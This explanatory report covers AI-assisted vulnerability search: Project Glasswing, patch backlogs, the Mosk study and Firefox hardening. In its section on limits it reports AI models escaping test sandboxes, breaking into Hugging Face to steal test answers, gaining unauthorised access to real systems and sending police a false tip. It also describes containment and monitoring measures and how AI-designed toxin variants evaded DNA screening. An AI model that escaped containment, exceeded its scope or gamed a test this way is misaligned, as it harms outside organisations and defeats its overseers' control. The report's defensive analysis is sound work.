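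Isolating a system until someone fixes it is the most reliable of these measures, provided the owner can do without the connection, which an online shop can't do without closing. A hospital pump can work on a separate network that no outsider can reach, and isolation is often the only option for an industrial controller that can't be fixed until its next shutdown.

Ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them costs the least, because it requires no extra staff. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited barely 1 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2025. At that rate, they would exploit perhaps five of the 520 flaws in the earlier backlog. If those five are spread evenly through the queue, a team that fixes flaws in order of arrival will take more than three weeks, on average, to fix each one. A ranking that put four of the five among the first 80 would get those four fixed within a week.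 Teams can already use forecasts such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

The timing of repair work also matters. Yun and colleagues trained a program to shift repair effort towards the periods when it was most useful. When they replayed the history of the open-source flaws, the program reduced the average number open by more than 90 percent on the same total budget. A real project would gain less, because volunteers can't move their hours from quiet weeks to busy ones.

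Ranking is weak because it relies on what attackers could do in the past. As exploits become easier to develop, attackers have less reason to be selective, so the 1 percent figure may rise. The PHP developers had effectively ranked their flaw as unlikely to be used, and they were right given what anyone knew in 2024. Defenders therefore need to review the flaws they have put off whenever a stronger model appears.

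## What happened when large firms got the stronger search system first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the strongest known model for finding flaws, and withheld it from everyone else. For a few months, these defenders had better search tools than the public, and probably better ones than most attackers. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from equal access therefore held for them about as well as they ever will. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in the project looking successful. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the main independent evidence by comparing the public flaw records of firms with and without the model.

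### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them. All of them could use the model to search their own software and open-source software for flaws.

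Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers cope. Participants could use the credits to write fixes as well as to search for flaws, but the volunteers who would have to handle many of the reports got a small share of the money.

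Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access on June 2 to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the members into a larger programme of vetted access, which also covers newer models.

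Firms in China and Russia could not join at any stage. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies with majority owners there, wherever the companies operate. That excluded Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, among others. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software to earn bounties did not get the model either.

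Those left out could use other models, but these were clearly weaker. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits for known browser flaws, Mythos scored 57.2. The best public American models scored about 40, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

### Ten thousand flaws and a few hundred patches

Anthropic reported in its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders couldn't check these totals because the partners had published few details.

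The open-source results are easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source projects, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its early figures. With the number of candidates from Anthropic's May update, they compare as follows:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
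| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100.

In May Anthropic said few flaws had been patched because most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day window, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The 90-day window no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

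Some of the reports may be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 other findings and confirmed 94 percent as real, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably not fix. More than 30,000 candidates had not had this review, and Anthropic says human checking limits how many it can report.

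Owners who fix their own code can patch flaws faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. In three weeks, business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software, though these flaws may have been less serious.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws listed publicly, though Anthropic had claimed 88 advisories. Anthropic has since named many more flaws, and for those still secret it publishes a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that it hasn't changed the details. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but the complaint about patches still looks fair for open-source software.

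### Firefox

Mozilla was not a member of Project Glasswing but got the model because it already worked with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla has published the most detailed results of any software maker.

An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)). Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The system assigns a file to each of many temporary machines and prompts the model to write a test that triggers a bug, stating that the file contains one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One was 15 years old and another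 was 20.

In April Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla therefore avoided the backlog that built up in many open-source projects, but it has paid engineers who could put other work aside.

Mozilla usually gives a flaw a high rating when a crash shows a dangerous kind of memory error, without checking whether anyone could exploit it. Even an exploitable flaw may not be enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker generally needs one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out.

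The model's failures also showed that an earlier defense worked. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates that JavaScript objects are built on, so Mozilla locked the templates. Its logs record many unsuccessful attempts by the model to use this route. That one design change had stopped a whole family of attacks, including some that nobody had tried yet.

In April Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026)). But Mozilla was still finding many flaws in the autumn. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the October 27 release fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high. In early November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown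 Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). Unless all 81 were in new code, months of searching with earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed some of them. An attacker with a model like GPT-6 Cyber could have found them too.

These fixes also give attackers more to study. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with such fixes. They gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases with an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved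 passwords as soon as a page loaded. The attack needed about $1,000 of computing.

Mozilla now releases updates every week. It keeps the tests that accompany a fix secret until the fix ships, because a test can show how to trigger the flaw. It also plans to publish fixes for flaws inside the sandbox and for escapes from it at different times, so an attacker studying recent fixes would learn at most half of what a full attack needs.

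### Thirteen firms and two comparison groups

Firefox's results alone can't show how much difference access to Mythos made, because public models were improving at the same time. Mosk addresses this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much one group changed after receiving something with how much a similar group changed without it over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in proportion, the gap between their changes is the effect.

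The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could not get the model at any point but make many of the same kinds of product as the firms with access, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Mosk follows both groups for six months before and six months after the launch. A second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms includes Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Mosk uses this group only up to May 2026, because some of its firms may have got the model in the June expansion.

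Compared with the Chinese firms, the firms with access increased the number of flaws they published by about 120 percent, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median, rose by about 150 percent. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, so the model was useful for more than memory errors.

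Mosk also considered whether the firms were just releasing old findings. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the extra flaws were new discoveries. The strongest evidence is the rise in flaws found by the firms' own security teams. The average firm published about four of these a month before it got access and 32 afterwards.

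The size of the effect is uncertain, and other estimates are lower than the headline figure. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40 percent, probably in part because this comparison ends before the firms' largest increases in June and later. But the non-Chinese firms could also use good public models from American companies, which the Chinese firms could not. When Mosk allows for a separate rise after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, the increase due to Mythos in the Chinese comparison falls to about 63 percent.

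Some of the 26 firms may also have had Mythos. Mosk counts Cloudflare among them, but Anthropic's May update names Cloudflare as a partner. Including Cloudflare probably makes little difference to the estimate, because it publishes so few flaws. It had found 2,000 bugs by late May but has no flaw records for April or May in Mosk's data. A company that fixes a flaw in a service on its own servers often has no reason to publish it, so counts of published flaws can miss most of what such a firm finds.

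Changes in record-keeping can have the opposite effect. Mozilla used to group the flaws it found itself, and in Firefox 150 three CVE records covered 316 of them. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds itself. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla expects the rules for CVE numbers to change, and warn that the counts alone are a poor measure of security. Mozilla is not one of Mosk's 13 firms, but if Google or Microsoft made a similar change in 2026, part of the increase would come from the change in record-keeping.

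Still, at least some of the increase is probably real. According to Mosk, Epoch AI found a similar spike in serious flaws at 21 large technology firms, and the partners' own accounts also suggest a real increase. An effect of 40 to 120 percent seems reasonable for the first months.

### Whether fixes slowed down

If the firms had been overwhelmed, they would likely have taken longer to fix flaws reported by outsiders. Mosk checked this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes these reports on to makers. Relative to other makers, the firms with access fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which pass many of the fixes on to users, also kept up, and their median time to a fix stayed at one day.

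This good news applies only to flaws that appear in the data. A flaw is included only after the software's maker has fixed or published it, so those still waiting for a first look are missing. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious ones by late May. Even allowing for the larger number of partners and for flaws that never get a record, there may have been a large backlog that the data didn't capture. The open-source figures show such a backlog directly.

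Mosk also can't see whether or when users install a fix, which is often the slowest step.

### Outside researchers and excluded firms

When a company finds more of its own flaws, fewer are left for the outside researchers who earn bounties by reporting them. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited for at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for the firms with access. After the launch, those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were just as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had changed targets rather than given up.

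This could spread the model's benefits. If Google's own team finds the flaws an outside researcher would have found, the researcher can spend that time on a smaller company's product that nobody was checking. But the change for each researcher was small. Even those who had done most of their work on the partners' code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years.

Outsiders' reports to the partners roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Many of them were probably using public AI models, though Mosk doesn't measure this. The 57 percent figure therefore measures the change among established specialists relative to other researchers, not a drop in the total number of outside reports. The specialists' reports on the partners' code had already been falling gradually during 2025, so part of the decline may have begun before Mythos.

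The excluded Chinese firms published more flaws after the launch. Their monthly total rose from 157 to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in their products. But the excluded firms still fell behind those with access. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it.

Excluding a firm because of its nationality also affects its customers, wherever they live. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers combine into large networks of infected devices that can attack an American hospital as easily as a Chinese one. But Anthropic had a serious reason for the restriction, since a model that helps a firm find flaws in its own products could also help its government find flaws in everyone else's. To fix the routers without sharing the model, someone with access to it would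 have to search them for flaws and report those flaws to the makers.

### A smaller share exploited, but not fewer flaws

The most important question is whether attackers succeeded less often. Mosk dates the first known attack on each flaw with two public catalogues of exploited flaws. The study uses "zero-day" in the strict sense. The results are:

| Outcome for firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
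| --- | --- | --- |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 65% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 66% |
| Share that were zero-days | Down 71% | Down 61% |
| Number exploited within three months | Not estimated | No clear change |

The fall of two thirds may not mean that defenders prevented any attacks, because the share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if attackers carry on exactly as before. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 20 of them. The next year, the firm also publishes 2,000 extra flaws that a better model found and no attacker knew about, and attackers exploit another 20. This dilution cuts the share from 2 percent to 0.67 percent, a drop of two thirds, without preventing any attacks.

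Pre-emption is what the defenders actually want. It happens when they find and fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used. If the model had found five of the second year's 20 flaws before the attackers did, the figures would look like this:

| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Second year, dilution only | 3,000 | 20 | 0.67% |
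| Second year, dilution and pre-emption | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |

The last two rows have similar shares, although the search prevented a quarter of the exploits in one case and none in the other. Only the number of exploited flaws clearly distinguishes the two cases.

In Mosk's data, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, with no measurable change after the launch. Mosk therefore attributes the fall in the share of flaws exploited to an increase in the total number published.

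Mosk's figures for individual firms add up to about 343 published flaws a month before the launch and 675 a month in April and May. If 6.5 were exploited each month in both periods, the share exploited would fall from 1.9 to 1.0 percent, or by about half, simply because more flaws were published. The estimated fall of two thirds is larger, but it is uncertain enough that this dilution could explain all of it.

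The "no change" result is also imprecise. The best estimate is that the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third relative to the 26 other firms, but the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 68 percent to a rise of 38 percent. After the launch, this comparison covers only flaws published in April and May. The data are therefore compatible with no pre-emption, substantial pre-emption, or a moderate increase in attacks.

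The comparison with Chinese firms doesn't help much. Over the period Mosk uses for it, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 for the firms with access. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light much later. Half of the known cases emerged more than 175 days after publication, while the typical case for the firms with access was known on the day of publication. A comparison that stops after one or three months therefore misses most of the Chinese cases.

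### Evidence for the premise of pre-emption

Attackers can learn from every published fix where to look, but Mosk finds no sign that finding extra flaws made matters worse in the first three months after publication. Attackers apparently used no more flaws than before, even though more usable ones were available. A widely used forecasting system rated the extra flaws just as likely as earlier ones to attract attacks, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with the number of flaws.

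The most likely explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the few flaws that gain them the most. That supports the premise of pre-emption, that defenders can find real flaws while attackers aren't using them. But fixing the extra flaws prevented no attacks if attackers would never have used them. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would later have chosen it and has no equally good flaw to use instead.

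The share of zero-days is especially misleading because it depends on how flaws are found. A security team often learns of a zero-day by investigating a break-in, so attackers have already exploited the flaw by the time it is recorded. A flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has no known attack. Adding thousands of such flaws to the records lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically, and Mosk's controls for severity and type of flaw can't remove this effect.

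Even if pre-emption works, its effect might not show up for some time. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The exploits in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average, so an attacker with a stock of them might not need to find another flaw for years. Attackers would feel a shortage only once defenders had found the flaws in that stock or the stock had run down.

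The numbers are also small. The firms with access have about four zero-days a month, or eight in the two months that the best comparison covers. Random variation alone would reduce that to four or fewer about 10 percent of the time, so a real halving could easily look like luck. The effect may also be much smaller. If defenders find about 13 percent of the flaws that attackers hold, as in the older studies of rediscovery, they would prevent only about one zero-day every two months.

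Some successes might never appear in the records. If a spy has been using a flaw without anyone noticing and a defender happens to fix it, the spying stops, but the records list the flaw as never exploited. The firms' own teams also detect some of the attacks, so better detection could raise the number of recorded attacks even as the real number fell. Mosk gets much the same results from the US government's catalogue alone, which depends less on any one company's reports.

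Later exploitation figures are less encouraging. Google's count of exploited zero-days doubled in August, though it covers all makers, not just those with Mythos. The increase doesn't contradict Mosk, since the count might have been even higher without the project, but attackers clearly had not run short of flaws. They may also use more of the published flaws as exploits get cheaper, and the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues shows how cheap exploits have already become.

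A longer period would make the test stronger, although attackers now have better models too, which could hide any benefit. At four a month, the 13 firms would have about 48 zero-days in a year. A fall to 24 would be hard to explain as chance, especially if other large firms saw no such fall. But normal variation could explain a fall to 42, roughly the number expected from the older rediscovery rates.

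## What limits on a defensive search system cost

Project Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code, but not the closed programs they buy from other companies. A flaw in one of those programs could let an attacker into a member's network just as easily. Every defensive search has limits like this. They keep the search from doing harm, but each one also puts some flaws out of reach. Several of these limits failed in 2026.

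### Six kinds of limit

| Limit on | Protects against | May leave unfound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Wasted effort and work nobody asked for | Kinds of flaw that the task doesn't mention |
| Targets | Break-ins at organisations that never gave permission | Flaws at suppliers and in the links between systems |
| Time | Runaway costs and tests during busy periods | Attacks that take long, unbroken work |
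| Tools | Deleted data and attack programs left behind | Flaws that only the banned tools would reveal |
| Network access | Harm to outsiders and leaked findings | Flaws that depend on outside services |
| Live systems | Outages and damage to real records | Mistakes in real settings, and slow reactions by staff |

An owner can state a limit in the instructions, build a barrier that enforces it, or have a monitor stop the search when it goes beyond the limit. Kues relied partly on instructions, telling his model to stay offline except to fetch code. Anthropic used a barrier for its searches with Mythos Preview, a container with no internet connection.

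Some limits hinder a defensive search much more than others. A ban on internet access has little effect when the job is to read source code and run a local copy, since searches inside closed containers found the flaws in FFmpeg and FreeBSD. A time limit can hinder the search much more, especially if it applies to each run separately. A hundred three-hour runs that all start from nothing may never find an attack that takes ten hours of continuous work. The three-hour limit that Heldt and colleagues used would have cut off even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network. Letting each run read the previous run's notes would recover some of the loss.

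### Rules of engagement and real intruders

Human red teams agree on written rules of engagement with the system's owner before a test begins. These usually list the systems in scope, the dates and hours, the forbidden techniques, and a person to call if something breaks. Most rule out overloading a service, deleting data, or copying more customer records than the team needs as proof. Many allow fake emails to staff, but not threats or bribes. A company also can't authorise an attack on its suppliers' machines.

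Intruders do all of these things. In 2020 a group hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. On the Friday before the July 4 weekend in 2021, criminals attacked hundreds of businesses through Kaseya, whose software manages other firms' computers. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data. A red team following ordinary rules could not have used any of these methods against the organization it was testing.

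Suppose that a share s of the flaws an attacker could use fall within the rules, and that the defender finds and closes a share q of those. Then

coverage = s × q

If s is 80 percent, raising q from 60 to 90 percent increases coverage from 48 to 72 percent. Even a perfect search can't cover more than 80 percent. An attacker who holds five flaws, picked without regard to the rules, has a 67 percent chance of holding at least one that the defender was never allowed to look for. An attacker who can guess the rules will do better by looking for flaws outside them.

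So a limited searcher can't match an unlimited attacker by searching alone. Defenders have found ways to make up some of the difference, however.

### Copies, assumed breaches and larger budgets

One way is to attack a full-scale copy, which testers can crash, wipe and restart. This works very well for a single program. Kues's installation of WordPress had the same flaw as millions of real sites. A company network is much harder to copy. AISI's designers needed five months to build Zero Energy, and an owner who copies a real network works from a list of what it is supposed to contain. A forgotten test server with an old password won't be on the list, which is the main reason it is dangerous. Some tests therefore have to use live systems, as regulators require of certain large banks.

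Another way is to assume that an intruder has already got in. For attacks that begin with a foothold in the network,

chance of takeover = chance of entry × chance of takeover after entry

The red team can't bribe an employee, so it can't measure the chance that an attacker gets in that way. But the owner can give the team an ordinary employee's account and measure the chance of takeover after entry. If repairs then lower that chance from 50 to 5 percent, the overall risk falls tenfold, whatever the chance of entry was. Drexler's exercises use the same method when they grant the red team a weapon that nobody has built. The method is especially valuable because it also covers entry routes that nobody has thought of. It helps much less when entry alone is enough to cause the harm, as at Coinbase, where the bribed support workers could see customer data as part of their jobs.

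Defenders can also do more of the searching that the rules allow. This raises q but leaves s unchanged, so it makes the most sense for a target like a code library, where most attacks have to come through inputs the defender is free to test. A hospital with hundreds of suppliers would probably gain more from an assumed-breach test than from another thousand hours of permitted searching.

### Whether a strong searcher can be a bounded service

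These limits all come from outside the search system. Drexler hoped to do better with systems that were themselves suited to limited tasks. He argues that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge of the world. His example is a translation system, which improves with extensive knowledge of medicine, law and everyday life, though its job is still to translate. He also argues that open-ended learning can develop skills that people then apply to limited tasks, but warns that learning about the world in a human-like way has risks of its own.

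Mythos Preview seems to support him at first because it is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic could still give each copy a single bounded job in a closed container. As Mosk points out, Anthropic did not train the model to find flaws. Its skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and it solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. Some of the search for flaws doesn't even need the strongest model, as the cheaper models in AISLE's benchmark showed.

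Autonomy is the problem, because a good searcher tries another approach when one fails, and a system trying to get around its own limits would need the same persistence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that hacking evaluations favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. Finding exploits means finding ways past barriers, which is hardly ever how a translation system succeeds, so Drexler's example of translation is an easier case.

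Drexler's idea of a period of unopposed preparation also fits security poorly, because it depends on strong services arriving before self-directed agents. Mythos Preview brought both at once, since it could search code for defenders and also take over AISI's simulated company network. Turning the service into an attacker took only a different instruction and a few tools, without building a separate agent.

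Drexler can reply that a model which can act as an agent doesn't have to act as one, and that people still choose the task, the tools and the container. That seems right. But people also have to build the task's boundaries, and to do so they have to allow for a system that is very good at finding what they overlooked.

### When the limits failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. OpenAI (2026) describes the test environment as highly isolated, with no outside connection except through a program that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and eventually reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test's solutions, so they broke into its servers and took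 solutions from its production database. Heldt and colleagues add that the agents coordinated through unauthorised channels and copied private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. That is a very narrow goal, so the incident suggests that a narrow goal may not keep a system's actions narrow. OpenAI relied on the barrier to rule out unacceptable ways of getting the answers, but the barrier was software with a flaw in it, and OpenAI was testing the models inside it for their ability to exploit flaws.

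Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had begun containing it before OpenAI's team made contact. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, added stricter controls and informed law enforcement. It also changed its alerting so that serious alarms reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. A red team restricted to office hours would have been unlikely to reveal the need for that change.

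OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. Searching logs afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first check, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later check of 481 million found no others as severe.

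AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one such failure. Defensive searches often involve thousands of runs, so they need a far lower rate. Even if only one run in 10,000 fails this way, a programme of 10,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

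In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, this time from internal use as well as evaluations. It divides them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effect. It classifies most of them as persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

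In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms. The limits held, but the people who wrote them hadn't thought of police tip forms, much as programmers fail to think of a strange input.

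Anthropic then turned off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This should have little effect on searches of source code, but it prevents tests of how a model behaves on real websites, where several of the problems had appeared. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic had also paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks.

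Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of protection. It now asks outside testers to use several:

- The model works in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the testers check the configuration before every evaluation.
- The instructions name the permitted targets and actions. They tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claiming that it has none, because a false claim may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.
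- A monitor that has been given the scope follows the run and ends it if the model goes outside.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from its environment, ideally inside a second one and under close human supervision.

The last measure applies defensive search to the search system's own container. This is sensible, but a failed escape attempt rules out only the escapes that this model could find in the time it had.

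Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that a task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. This conflicts with telling the model that there is a flaw to find, which Kues and Mozilla both did and which has made searches more productive. If there is no flaw, the model has an impossible task. A defender can still tell the model there is one, but should use a stronger container and accept "nothing found" as an answer.

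### Who should hold the unfixed findings

A successful search produces a list of unfixed flaws, and anyone who steals the list can skip the search. Thousands of the flaws reported through Anthropic's open-source work alone have no known patch. Such collections may be attractive targets. In the July incident, the models went to Hugging Face to look for stored solutions.

People have stolen lists of flaws before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged user's password to read its private bug records, including those of 53 severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of them before the intruder saw them, but it believed the intruder had used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users. Two years later a group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit widely attributed to the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many users had not installed it, and the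 WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers.

The size of the store depends on how long each finding stays in it:

average number held = findings per month × average months held

Anthropic reports roughly 650 findings a month to maintainers. At that rate, if each finding waits six months for a fix, the store of unfixed findings reaches 3,900. Cutting the wait to two months reduces it to 1,300. Faster repair therefore protects the software and also leaves fewer findings that could leak.

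The maker of the software needs the details to fix the flaw, and the finder usually needs them to check the fix. It's hard to justify giving the details to anyone else by default. Since 2021 China has required makers to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, which gives a state that also hacks a central collection of many unfixed flaws. Other governments that held such a register would also be tempted to use it for hacking.

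It is less obvious whether one well-guarded store is better than many small ones. If a single store holds 5,000 flaws and has a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, the expected loss is 100 flaws a year. If 50 makers hold 100 flaws each, with the same 2 percent risk, the expected loss is still 100, but the chance of at least one theft rises from 2 to 64 percent and the chance of losing all 5,000 nearly vanishes. Splitting the store is probably right for large software makers, since the theft of all 5,000 flaws at once could overwhelm everyone's capacity to repair them. It is a worse idea for volunteers who would keep the reports in an ordinary mailbox. A finder could hold the encrypted details for them and release each one when a maintainer is ready to work on it.

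The search system should be able to add its own reports to the store of findings but not read what is there. In July the agents put private test data where anyone could download it, and an agent with access to earlier findings could do the same with those. Working exploits should be kept apart from the written descriptions, so that a thief who gets only the descriptions would still have to develop the exploits.

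Once a fix has passed its tests, the maker can delete the exploit, except for whatever it needs to check that the flaw hasn't come back. Flaws that nobody will ever fix are harder to handle. Keeping them secret for years doesn't protect users and leaves details that attackers could steal. After a deadline, it is usually better to tell users enough to disconnect the product or filter its traffic, even though attackers will read the same warning.

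When nobody has time to check thousands of candidates, a defender who can repeat a search for $25 could also delete the low-priority ones and search again when someone is free to make repairs. The second search may miss some of what the first one found, as AISLE's repeated scans did, so this would be a poor way to handle anything that looks serious. Deleting the results hides the flaws only from thieves who can't run an equally good search themselves.

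## Searching institutions and procedures for weaknesses

Kues's search of WordPress was useful because he had his own copy to attack, he could tell from a protected file when the attack had worked, and one fix could reach millions of sites and stay in place.

Attackers also exploit laws, checkpoints and people, which rarely offer defenders all three advantages. Defenders can't copy an airport checkpoint onto a server. A court may have to decide whether a tax scheme works, and no update can change the habits of thousands of hospital employees overnight. How well defensive search works in these settings depends on which advantages are missing.

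### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The screening of DNA orders is the case closest to software. Many companies that sell custom DNA to laboratories check who the customer is. They also check, mostly with software, whether the order resembles a known toxin or pathogen.

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. As Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of the poison ricin. Two large DNA companies then ran thousands of these versions through their screening software. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the software missed all of them in some tests.

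The team then tested 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports about 76,000 altered versions. The software recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, and Ticong reports that one tool flagged only about 23 percent. After the makers updated their tools, average detection rose to 72 percent. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports 97 percent detection for the variants most likely to still work as toxins. The higher figure matters more because a variant that has lost its toxicity is harmless.

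The researchers worked entirely on computers and made no proteins, so they could only predict which variants were dangerous. They knew which variants the software had flagged but had to partly guess which ones it should have flagged. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins was reassuring, because it suggested that the design tools of the time might not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated software and still keep it working.

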